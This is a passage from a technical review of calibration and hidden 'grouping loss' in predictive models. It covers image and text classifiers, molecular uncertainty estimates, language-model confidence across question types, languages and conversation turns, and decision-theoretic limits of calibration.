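The last column is the square root of the grouping loss, which puts it on the same scale as the probabilities. Isotonic recalibration removed nearly all the calibration loss, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues fitted it under ideal conditions, on images or questions of the same unfamiliar kind as the test data. A company that recalibrated on ordinary photographs and then classified pictures of tattoos would have both calibration loss and grouping loss.

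The clearest example is the snow images, on which ConvNeXt Large had a calibration loss of only 0.002 even without recalibration. A reliability diagram would have shown little wrong, but the network's confidence was typically at least 18 percentage points away from its true chance of being right. When each image received one of 19 corruptions at random, the estimate fell by about half. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suspect that the errors from one corruption cancel those from another. If so, the mixture of cases in a test set affects both how much hidden error there is and how much of it this method can find.

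On ordinary ImageNet photographs, none of the networks had an estimated grouping loss above 0.002 after recalibration. This may be partly because the last step of such a network is a logistic regression on its last internal layer, and fitting that regression balances the training errors for each of its inputs, as in the example of the two towns. The decision trees searched the same layer for leftover errors, so they had little to find on data like the training data. The balance need not hold for images of snow or tattoos. The low estimates also reflect only the information that the last layer retains. If the network had discarded a useful detail of the photograph, as the cancer model ignored the blood marker, the trees could not have found it.

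For the same reason, AlexNet's small hidden error on ImageNet-R is only weak evidence in its favor. AlexNet is a much older and weaker network, and its last-layer features may contain too little information about the images for a tree to separate the easy ones from the hard ones.

In 2025, Perez-Lebel and colleagues returned to text classifiers and estimated how much recalibration and further training could each improve decisions based on a model. They used these estimates to identify the cases in which fine-tuning gave better decisions than recalibration alone. Hidden error in text classifiers is therefore sometimes, but not always, large enough to justify more training.

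### Uncertainties for molecules and materials

The neural network that Pernot found to lack adaptivity predicts the atomization energy of small molecules, which is the energy needed to separate a molecule into its atoms. Busk and colleagues, who built the network, had already recalibrated its uncertainties with isotonic regression. The test set held 13,885 molecules from QM9, a standard collection.

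On average the uncertainties were right. The mean squared z-score was 0.96, against a target of 1. Pernot then sorted the molecules into 100 bins, computed a 95% confidence interval for the mean squared z-score in each, and counted the bins whose interval contained 1. For a perfect model this should be about 95% of them:

| Molecules sorted by | Bins that pass |
|---|---|
| Stated uncertainty (consistency) | 86% |
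| Molecular mass (adaptivity) | 60% |
| Share of atoms other than carbon and hydrogen (adaptivity) | 62% |

Pernot found that the stated uncertainties were 40% to 80% too large for molecules lighter than about 120 daltons, and perhaps 20% too small for those above 130. A reliability diagram with ten bins showed no major problem. Most of the molecules weigh between 120 and 130 daltons, where the uncertainties were about right, and this group dominates any average. A chemist who works with light molecules would have reason to distrust predictions that are quite good. That could waste experiments, though it is less harmful than trusting poor predictions.

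Pernot could not run the same adaptivity test on materials, because Palmer and colleagues had published errors and uncertainties for several models of diffusion and of perovskites (a family of crystals) but not the features of each material. Consistency was uneven even after recalibration. A random forest's uncertainties were right on average, but those near the smallest values were too large by 50% for diffusion and by up to 100% for perovskites. Pernot considers the original reliability diagrams, which had few bins and no error bars, often too optimistic.

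Prediction intervals can also be right overall but wrong for some kinds of input. Hu and colleagues scaled two sets of intervals for a model of the forces between atoms so that each set contained the right share of outcomes overall. The widths in one set depended on how far a molecule's features were from the training data, and those in the other on distances in the network's internal representation. When Pernot sorted the cases into bins by the first kind of distance, the first set contained far too many outcomes in some bins and far too few in others. The second set was close to right at the 95% level, except in the extreme bins, but not at the 68% level.

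### Recalibration that uses the covariates

To reduce error that depended on age, Kelly and Smyth used a small decision tree to split the calibration data into at most four age groups, each with at least a tenth of the cases, and then recalibrated the confidence within each group. For the income model, the error by age fell from 9.59% to 2.11%, while the ECE stayed at 1.64%. For the bank model, the error by age fell from 2.83% to 0.52%. Accuracy did not change for either model.

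The repair mostly reduced the error for the chosen variable. In the income model, fixing the error by age lowered the error by years of education only from 9.95% to 8.53%, and the error by working hours from 7.94% to 6.02%, so most of the other errors remained.

Finer groups brought a different problem. Pernot (2023), in *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty*, went back to the molecules and their original uncertainties, which were nearly twice too large. The method sorts 10,000 molecules into bins and multiplies the uncertainties in each bin by whatever factor makes them right there. It then applies the same factors to the 13,885 test molecules. The table converts Pernot's scores into the typical percentage by which the uncertainties in a bin remain off:

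| Scaling factor depends on | By uncertainty, test data | By mass, data used for scaling | By mass, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty (40 bins) | 10% | 17% | 16% |
| Mass (80 bins) | 19% | 7% | 22% |
| Both (20 × 20 bins) | 14% | 7% | 13% |
| Perfect uncertainties, simulated | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Scaling by uncertainty worked about as well as isotonic regression, which scored 10% and 16% on the test data. Scaling by mass looked excellent on the molecules used to compute the factors, but on new molecules it did worse than scaling by uncertainty, even when judged by mass. With 80 bins, each factor was computed from only 125 molecules, so many of the apparent corrections must have been noise. The two-way scheme, with 25 molecules per bin, slightly improved the result by mass but worsened the result by uncertainty, and its uncertainties were no longer right on average.

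No scheme achieved both consistency and adaptivity, and Pernot doubts that simple recalibration after training can. That may be too pessimistic in general, since it rests on one dataset. Kelly and Smyth had fewer calibration cases (2,500 for the income model), but they divided them into at most four groups, and their corrections carried over to new data.

Wagstaff and Dietterich (2023), in *Hidden Heterogeneity*, compare each new case with similar cases in the calibration data instead of using fixed groups. Their method averages the outcomes of those cases, giving more weight to the most similar. To measure similarity, they train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and count how often two cases end up in the same leaf. The forest's inputs are the covariates and the original model's predictions.

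They also propose a test of whether this is worth doing. A small classifier is trained only on the calibration cases with nearly the same prediction as the new case, and its Brier score on them is compared with the original model's. They call the improvement "hidden heterogeneity". If the covariates can still separate cases that the model gave nearly the same prediction, the new classifier will score better.

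Their main experiments used 500 images to train each classifier and 3,000 to recalibrate it. The first four rows below are for telling handwritten 4s from 9s, and the last is for the easier task of telling 1s from 7s:

| Classifier | Hidden heterogeneity | Original Brier score | After isotonic regression | After using similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.25 | 0.247 | 0.111 | 0.017 |
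| Decision tree | 0.08 | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.022 |
| Random forest | 0.04 | 0.050 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.023 |
| Linear support vector machine, 1s and 7s | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.008 |

(The published figures are twice as large, as Kull and Flach's were.)

Across all the tabular datasets, the gains were strongly correlated with the measured heterogeneity. But only part of the gain corrects error that a prediction-only check misses. For naive Bayes, isotonic regression alone achieved more than half the improvement, and a reliability diagram would have revealed that part of the error. The decision tree is a better example of missed error, because isotonic regression hardly helped it, while using similar cases cut its score by nearly three quarters.

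The 3,000 extra images used for recalibration were six times as many as the training images, so the similarity method is in effect a new and better-informed classifier. After it was applied, all four classifiers of 4s and 9s scored between 0.017 and 0.023, however bad they had been before, which suggests that most of the information came from the new images. The method is no less useful to somebody who has bought a model and can't retrain it, which is the situation Wagstaff and Dietterich had in mind, but their gains are weaker evidence about models that already had plenty of data.

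With few calibration cases, the method generally did poorly. It needed about 500 to show large benefits for naive Bayes and the decision tree, and about 1,500 to help the random forest. For three pretrained image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, measured heterogeneity was very low, and ordinary recalibration gave the best results. Wagstaff and Dietterich therefore recommend calibrating with similar cases when heterogeneity is high and calibration data are plentiful, and using a method such as Platt scaling otherwise.

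### When the hidden error is large

The small errors come mostly from strong classifiers on data like their training data: the Yelp model, the image networks on ordinary photographs, and BART on familiar topics. The large errors come from models too crude to tell different cases apart, like the income network or the decision tree trained on only 500 digits. They also occur when the data have changed, as with paintings, snow and new topics, even if the model is excellent.

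Data shift can plausibly cause hidden error because it rarely affects all cases equally. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found that, at similar confidence, the networks were right more often about sketches than about tattoos or embroidery. Ordinary recalibration does not remove this difference. High accuracy on familiar data does not guarantee low hidden error either, as ConvNeXt Large was the most accurate network on ordinary photographs but had the most measured hidden error on ImageNet-R.

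The molecules fit this pattern less well. The network's test molecules came from the same collection as its training data, but its uncertainties were still miscalibrated when checked by molecular mass. A model can predict energies well without being good at estimating the size of its errors.

These results don't show how common large hidden errors are. Most of the researchers wanted to show that such errors exist, so they chose datasets and covariates that could reveal them. Kelly and Smyth concentrated on variables with high errors, which is sensible for diagnosis but overstates the error for a typical variable. But they checked one variable at a time, so they may have missed larger errors that depend on a combination of variables, such as age and education.

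The estimates of grouping loss have the opposite bias. Apart from sampling error, they can only be too low. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado describe a way to estimate the whole loss by treating a more powerful model's predictions as the true probabilities, but the estimate is only as good as that model. For the cancer model, it would be zero if the more powerful model also ignored the blood marker.

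## Is a language model's confidence calibrated within each kind of question?

When a language model answers a question, it can also give a confidence, which is a probability that the answer is right. This confidence is the prediction $f(X)$, and the outcome $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The covariates are whatever else we know about the case, such as the question's topic, difficulty, language and wording, the answer itself, and the earlier conversation.

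One can get a language model's confidence in an answer by asking it for a number, by computing it from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer, or by asking the same question repeatedly and measuring how well the answers agree. These methods can give very different results, so a calibration error applies to a particular combination of model and method.

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, give the example of a model that answers questions about the capitals of US states and supplies academic citations for theorems. It will probably be right more often about the capitals. Suppose it gives 80% confidence to both kinds of answer, and 70% of these answers are capitals. If it is right about 95% of the capitals and 45% of the citations, then 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 45% = 80% of the answers are right. The model is perfectly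 calibrated at 80% confidence, but more than half of these citations are wrong.

The "true" probability of a right answer is less clear. Sacramento either is or isn't the capital of California, so once we fix the question and the answer, the probability may be just 0 or 1, as Detommaso and colleagues note. A useful $Q(x)$ has to condition on less, such as the topic and difficulty, and it then depends on which covariates we list, as the chance of rain does.

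### Too confident on hard questions, not confident enough on easy ones

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of English questions, after committing to an analysis plan. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test and when judging whether a given answer was true. On science trivia and reading comprehension, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

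These question sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty and little else. Each question gives a person's sex and minimum age, and the model outputs a guess of the age at death and a probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the true probability, so researchers can compare the model's confidence with $Q(x)$ itself, which is rarely possible.

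When the guess had to be within 1 year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose by only 46 percentage points, while the true probability rose by 82.

| Model | Mean confidence | Mean true probability | ECE | Growth of overconfidence with difficulty |
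|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9% | 48.4% | 0.142 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

The last column gives the slope of a regression of overconfidence on difficulty, where difficulty is 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess is right. If the model's guesses are close to the best ones, a slope of 0 means that confidence falls by as much as the chance of being right as difficulty increases, and a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. The slope averaged 0.17 for the five models marketed as reasoning models and 0.73 for the other six.

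GPT-4o's confidence was only about 5 points too high on average, but a slope of 0.60 implies that GPT-4o's overconfidence is about 30 points greater on a question that is 50 points harder. Even for o3, whose mean confidence was almost exactly right, overconfidence would differ by about 15 points between questions with a 10% and a 90% chance of success.

Michael and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. People show the same pattern. Testing for it fairly requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the answers, as in LifeEval, because even an ideal forecaster will look overconfident if we pick out the questions it got wrong.

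### How newer models compare

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. There were 50 questions of each of four types: spatial reasoning, exact calculation, looking up a word in a well-known book, and "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The newest models date from the first half of 2026, and a human volunteer with internet access had one minute per question.

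| Forecaster | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning effort) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
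| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The last column is $a(1-a)$, the score a model with accuracy $a$ would get by giving $a$ as its confidence on every question. Claude Opus 4.6 scored much better than that, so its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored about the same by giving a confidence of 69% every time.

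ffrench-Constant and colleagues use a different yardstick. They point out that five of the models score worse than 0.1875, the expected score of somebody who guesses at random among four options and always states 25%. That comparison is unfair to some models. Being right a quarter of the time is easier to predict in squared error than being right two thirds of the time, so Claude Opus 4.1 scores worse than the random guesser even though its confidence carries useful information.

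The errors also differed by type of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and words in books but slightly underconfident about unknowable facts. The stronger models tended to give 25% confidence for unknowable facts and were right far more often than that. An ECE computed over all 200 questions doesn't show these differences, though their size is uncertain because there were only 50 questions per type.

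### The mix of questions sets the overall figure

The LifeEval results show how much the choice of questions matters. The models were 24.6 points overconfident on the hardest tasks and 11.5 points underconfident on the easiest. In a test made up only of these two kinds, the average overconfidence would depend on their shares:

| Share of hardest tasks | Average overconfidence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 24.6 points |
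| 50% | 6.6 points |
| 32% | about 0 |
| 0% | −11.5 points |

The models would be the same in every row. Likewise, the 9 points of overconfidence that Michael and colleagues found across their six question sets would change if the sets had different sizes.

The published calibration error of a single method varies just as widely between kinds of question. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE for Llama-3.1-8B of 0.046 on TriviaQA and 0.386 on TruthfulQA, whose questions are built around common misconceptions. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026), the ECE of stated confidence, averaged over 11 models, was 0.15 on science questions (SciQ) and 0.61 on PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and works. A user whose mix of questions differs from the benchmark's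 needs the figure for each kind.

### Languages

Comparing calibration across languages is difficult because a benchmark in one language may contain harder questions than a benchmark in another. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) avoids this problem by giving models the same items in each language. It covers models that researchers fine-tuned to output a probability for each option, and finds that their calibration is worse in languages with little training data.

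*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) also uses human-translated questions, in up to 122 languages. On the 15 languages of one benchmark, ECE and the Brier score were both worse on average for languages with little training data. The difference was at most 1.3 points out of 100 for the model LLaMA3, but between 2 and 5.5 points for Aya. Accuracy is also lower in these languages, so part of the language effect may again be due to difficulty, because a question that is easy for the model in English can be hard for it in Bangla.

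These differences can affect who gets better service. Companies can save money by letting a small model answer first and passing the questions with the lowest confidence to a larger one. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* with three pairs of small models in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. When they ranked questions from all four languages together by confidence, the share passed on differed between languages by up to 30 percentage points.

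That gap does not prove miscalibration, since a model that is worse in Urdu should send more Urdu questions to the larger model. But when Hossen and colleagues sent the same share of questions in every language, overall accuracy hardly fell. The differences in confidence between languages therefore seem to have been little help in predicting where the larger model would improve the answers.

How well low confidence identified the errors that the larger model could correct also varied by task. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.71 for sorting texts by topic, 0.61 for reading comprehension and 0.51 for knowledge and reasoning.

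### Wording, and the answer itself

Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of measuring confidence. Rewording the instructions, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", had a small effect. On SciQ, confidence typically varied by about 1 to 11 points, depending on the method. The researchers didn't reword the questions themselves, which might have a larger effect.

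More seriously, they found that stated confidence changed little when the answer changed, even though two incompatible answers to a question with one right answer cannot both deserve 80% confidence. They drew ten answers to each question and compared the confidence in answers that meant the same thing with the confidence in answers that didn't. For stated confidence, the difference was only about 3 points on SciQ and 7 on PopQA.

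Xia and colleagues showed in a simulation that ECE does not detect this. Each question has a difficulty $d$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each answer to it is right with probability $1-d$. A confidence score that equals $1-d$ whatever the answer has an ECE of about zero and a Brier score of $E[d(1-d)] = 1/6$. If the covariates include the answer and determine whether it is right, the entire Brier score is grouping loss.

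One method in their experiments works much like this score. A small classifier takes only the question as input and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. Its ECE was fairly low, 0.06 on SciQ and 0.08 on PopQA, and its predictions did not depend at all on the model's actual answer.

### Later turns of a conversation

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked models a question and then tried to talk them out of the answer. They computed confidence from the probabilities of the words in each reply. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ECE rose sharply on all three question sets:

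| Questions | ECE, first answer | ECE, after persuasion | ECE, turns pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 6.4% | 26.4% | 9.4% |
| SciQ | 7.3% | 21.6% | 12.1% |
| Natural Questions | 24.1% | 35.0% | 27.5% |

After persuasion, the model was much too confident, and it switched from a right answer to a wrong one far more often than from wrong to right. On TriviaQA, the pooled calibration error of 9.4% would look acceptable to most developers. It is probably so low because overconfidence on some turns cancels underconfidence on others when the turns share the same bins.

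Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to match the accuracy at each turn, and it reduced the two TriviaQA errors to 5.0% and 2.3%. The turn number is an unusually convenient covariate because the user and the developer both know it for certain.

### How to form groups when the data are text

Somebody has to create the groups first, because a question typed by a user doesn't come with recorded covariates, such as the age column in a census record. A group is useful only if knowing it helps predict whether the answer is right when we already know the model's confidence.

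The simplest way to group questions is by label. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) used a knowledge base to generate questions about people, companies and songs, and to supply facts such as a person's nationality. They measured a person's popularity by the number of links to their Wikipedia page.

Detommaso and colleagues group questions without labels in two ways. First, they convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar texts get similar numbers, and group prompts whose numbers are close. Second, they ask the language model itself yes-or-no questions about the prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics or requires only high-school knowledge. Groups based on these answers can overlap, since the answer to more than one question may be yes.

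A third approach searches for groups of questions where the confidence is miscalibrated. Chen and colleagues fitted a decision tree to the model's embeddings of the questions, as Perez-Lebel and colleagues had done for photographs. This search can reveal errors that nobody thought to look for, but the groups it finds may be hard to describe to a user.

Covariates can also come from the model's written reasoning. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) uses a language model to check whether the reasoning expresses uncertainty, revises an earlier claim or considers several plausible answers. The reasoning is useful if it is statistically related to the model's errors, even if it doesn't faithfully describe how the model reached its answers.

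### Hidden error in answers about people and songs

Chen and colleagues were the first to study grouping loss in models that generate text. They asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured its confidence by whether its repeated answers agreed. The overall reliability diagram was close to the diagonal. Calibration was satisfactory on questions about Americans and French people, but very poor on questions about almost all the Indian and Chinese people.

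They then measured the losses for three relations and two ways of getting a confidence. These are some of the results:

| Model, questions and source of confidence | Brier score | Calibration loss | Grouping loss (at least) | Typical hidden error (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, birth years, repeated answers | 0.057 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 3 points |
| Mistral-7B, composers, repeated answers | 0.121 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 7 points |
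| LLaMA-7B, composers, repeated answers | 0.293 | 0.128 | 0.023 | 15 points |
| Mistral-7B, birth years, stated | 0.751 | 0.695 | 0.002 | 4 points |
| Mistral-7B, composers, stated | 0.642 | 0.473 | 0.048 | 22 points |

(The published losses are twice as large, as Kull and Flach's were.)

The stated confidence of these small models was so poorly calibrated that an ordinary reliability diagram would have been enough to reject it. The error that such a diagram hides matters more for the better method, whose diagram looks fine. For birth years, this error averages only a few points because small groups get little weight in the average, but it is very large for some nationalities. The estimate is also only a lower bound on the grouping loss. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) has since introduced estimators that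 converge to the full loss as the data grow.

Chen and colleagues reduced the grouping loss by recalibrating the confidence separately in each group, which also improved the Brier score.

### What recalibration within groups adds

Recalibrating each group separately is difficult when groups overlap, because correcting one group can make another less calibrated. Detommaso and colleagues therefore introduced multicalibration to language models, using a procedure that repeatedly corrects the combination of group and confidence level with the largest error. They reported that it substantially improved both calibration within groups and accuracy compared with existing methods. They had to modify the procedure to limit overfitting, since some combinations contained very few answers.

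Fedorova and colleagues later found that a predictor calibrated within topics can still have large calibration errors for groups of answers within a topic. When Qwen3-8B's corrected confidence in its answers to computer-security questions was between 70% and 80%, it averaged 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were right. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the written reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% for the rest, even though average confidence was almost the same in the two groups (75.6% and 76.4%).

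The published percentages imply that the groups held only 34 and 53 answers, and Fedorova and colleagues presumably chose a striking example. Their results on four full benchmarks are better evidence. All the scores below are Brier scores on new questions:

| Recalibration uses | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original confidence) | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
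| Confidence only | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Confidence and topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Confidence and reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Confidence, topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Ordinary recalibration, which uses only the confidence, gave the largest improvement on every benchmark. Adding topic and reasoning groups then cut the remaining score by 18% to 26%. Since ordinary recalibration should have removed nearly all the calibration loss, most of this further gain must come from reducing grouping loss. The drop of 0.025 on MMLU corresponds to a typical hidden error of about 16 percentage points, and the drops on the other three benchmarks correspond to about 20.

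Reasoning groups helped more than topic groups on three of the four benchmarks. They also improved calibration within topics, although the procedure did not use the topics. The pattern of errors seems to depend partly on how the model reasoned, regardless of the subject.

The gains come from one fairly small model. Some of them might be achieved more simply by letting whatever produces the original confidence read the reasoning. The method also needs right-or-wrong labels for questions like those users will ask, and such labels are expensive for anything harder to mark than trivia.

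### Does a low calibration error justify trust in one answer?

Suppose a developer reports a low ECE, and the model gives an answer with 76% confidence. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated at that confidence, we can conclude that the answer has a 76% chance of being right only if our question is like a random draw from the benchmark and we know nothing else that bears on whether the answer is right.

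Users nearly always have other information. If the reasoning behind a computer-security answer wavers between two options, a user who reads it should put the chance that the answer is right nearer 50% than 76%. A user whose arguments have just led the model to change its answer should also trust the new confidence less than the first. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* argues likewise that calibration on average is hard to interpret when making a decision, and proposes a recalibration method that works within groups of questions and answers.

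A long answer can be partly right. In an example from Abbasli and colleagues, three of a response's four claims are correct, and a reader given only an overall confidence of 70% can't tell which claim to doubt. Their method therefore splits responses into claims and gives each its own confidence. For GPT-4o, this gave an ECE of 0.006 on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA it gave 0.412, much worse than the 0.118 from ordinary recalibration, because the model confidently repeated claims that follow from a false premise in the question.

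## When is calibration given the prediction alone enough?

Someone who sees only a calibrated prediction can do no better than treat it as the true probability. This is the best argument for checks that ignore covariates, and it also supports a principle that statisticians have defended for four decades.

### The prequential principle

Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, introduced the "prequential" approach, which judges a forecaster only on forecasts and outcomes. Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability*, later stated the principle exactly. A criterion may depend on the forecasts actually issued and the outcomes, but not on how the forecaster produced the forecasts or what the forecaster would have said if earlier outcomes had been different.

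Dawid and Vovk rule out testing a weather forecaster on probabilities the forecaster never issued, even if we could calculate them from the forecaster's complete probability model and compare them with the weather. One such probability is the chance of rain on day 100 as it looked on day 1. Two models that disagree about these probabilities can produce identical daily forecasts.

The principle lets us judge a person, a committee and a secret formula by the same standard. Gneiting and colleagues add that a user choosing between competing forecasters cares about absolute performance, regardless of whether one forecaster had less information.

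The principle is also stricter than it looks, because a checker may use past outcomes. In one of Dawid and Vovk's tests, a gambler starts with £1 and bets against the forecaster at the forecaster's own odds, without ever risking debt. If the forecasts are good, the gambler should not be able to win without limit. In the rainy town, the forecaster always says 25%, but it rains on 55% of days after a wet day and 15% of days after a dry one. After a wet day, the gambler puts 55% of the money on rain and 45% on dry weather. This multiplies the money by 0.55/0.25 = 2.2 if it rains and by 0.45/0.75 = 0.6 if it doesn't. If the gambler also bets 15% on rain and 85% on dry weather after each dry day, the money doubles about every nine or ten days.

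According to Dawid and Vovk, Dawid proved in 1985 that if two forecasters are both right on average over enough selections of days, their forecasts must eventually agree.

The blood marker in the cancer example, by contrast, isn't in the record of forecasts and outcomes, so if the patients arrive in random order, a gambler who sees only that record can't make money betting against a constant forecast of 0.6. Resin and colleagues leave such covariates out on purpose.

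### The best decision from a prediction alone

Suppose a user has to choose an action $a$, which costs $L(a,1)$ if the event happens and $L(a,0)$ if it does not. Among cases with a calibrated prediction of $s$, the event happens in a share $s$, so the average cost is

$$E[L(a,Y) \mid f(X)=s] = s\,L(a,1) + (1-s)\,L(a,0).$$

This is also the expected loss for a single case with a true probability of $s$, so the best action for such a case is also best for the whole group. Because this holds at every $s$, no rule that uses only the prediction can do better, and users' average loss is exactly what they expected. The proof doesn't require the cases in a group to have similar risks.

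When the choice is whether to treat a patient, the best rule is to treat if the prediction is above a threshold

$$t = \frac{\text{cost of an unnecessary treatment}}{\text{cost of an unnecessary treatment} + \text{cost of a missed case}}.$$

If a missed cancer and an unnecessary treatment are equally bad, the threshold for treatment is 50%. If a missed cancer is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%.

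A user making a single decision with a known threshold doesn't even need calibration. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that miscalibration does no harm as long as the prediction and the observed frequency are on the same side of the threshold. A prediction of 90% when the frequency is 70% leads to the right choice at a threshold of 50%, but not at 80%. Calibration is valuable because it serves users with any threshold, including thresholds the developer doesn't know about.

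Calibration can be enough for an insurer for a similar reason. Gatti calls calibration given the price a minimal requirement for insurance, because each group of customers who pay the same price then covers its own costs on average. Some customers may subsidize others in their group, as in the example of customers who cost 2, 6 and 10, but this costs the insurer nothing as long as they all stay.

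### What the missing covariates cost

The proof compares only decision rules that use the prediction alone. A rule that also uses the covariates can do better. Suppose that each unnecessary treatment and each missed cancer incurs a loss of 1. The cancer model predicts 0.6 for everybody, so the best rule based on its prediction is to treat everybody. The average loss is then 0.40 per patient, because 40% of them don't have cancer. A doctor who knows that the true risk is 1.0 with the blood marker and 0.2 without it treats only the patients with the marker. The doctor misses the cancers in the other half, where 20% of patients have the disease, so the average loss is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 per patient. Ignoring the marker therefore adds 0.30 per patient to the loss.

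How much it costs depends on the threshold. In the table, the costs of the two errors always add up to 2, so the 50% row is the case above:

| Treat if the risk is above | Cost per patient, prediction only | Cost per patient, true risks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

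A calibrated prediction is enough whenever all the cases that receive it have true risks on the same side of the decision threshold. At a threshold of 10%, for example, every patient should be treated whatever the marker shows, so the marker doesn't help with this decision. It helps most at a threshold of 60%, which equals the prediction.

In practice we don't know the true risks, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues derive bounds on this extra cost. Let $C$ be the observed frequency at a given prediction and $\mathrm{GL}$ the variance of the true probabilities there. With the costs scaled as in the table and $C \ge t$, the extra cost is at least

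$$2\,\max\{\mathrm{GL} - (1-C)(C-t),\ 0\}$$

and at most

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{GL} + (C-t)^2} - (C-t).$$

For the cancer model, $C$ is 0.6 and $\mathrm{GL}$ is 0.16. At a threshold of 50%, the bounds are 0.24 and 0.31, and the actual figure is 0.30. The term $(1-C)(C-t)$, here 0.04, is the largest variance the risks could have without any of them falling below the threshold. A smaller variance may do no harm, but it often does some.

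Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested these ideas on hate speech detection with six pretrained models, 14 datasets and 11 thresholds. They split the excess loss from each model's decisions into parts due to miscalibration and grouping loss. Their estimate of the miscalibration part explained 88% of the variation in how much isotonic recalibration improved the decisions, while ECE and similar measures explained very little. This fits the theory, since miscalibration affects decisions only near the threshold.

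The estimate of the second part explained about half the variation in how much four further methods gained over recalibration, while the usual measures, including the Brier score, explained at most a tenth. The four methods included retraining the network's last layer and training a new model on the text features together with the original prediction. More elaborate recalibration methods did not beat isotonic regression, so recalibration seems to have a limit. Going beyond that limit can take far more computing time. One of the four methods took about ten million times as much as isotonic regression. A faster method, which recalibrates separately within groups of similar texts, gave smaller gains.

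A developer can use the two estimates to decide whether recalibration is enough. But the method captures only part of the grouping loss, so a low estimate of that loss is weaker evidence than a high one.

### Users who know something else

People seldom act on a model's prediction alone. A doctor who has seen the blood marker learns nothing from the cancer model's 0.6 and should use 1.0 or 0.2, depending on the marker. Usually, though, the doctor's knowledge and the model's prediction are both useful, and the doctor has to combine them.

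Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that a perfectly calibrated model can make this surprisingly hard. Here is an example with four equally common kinds of patient. The cells give the share who are ill:

| | Model says 40% | Model says 60% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor thinks illness less likely | 60% | 30% | 45% |
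| Doctor thinks illness more likely | 20% | 90% | 55% |
| Average | 40% | 60% | 50% |

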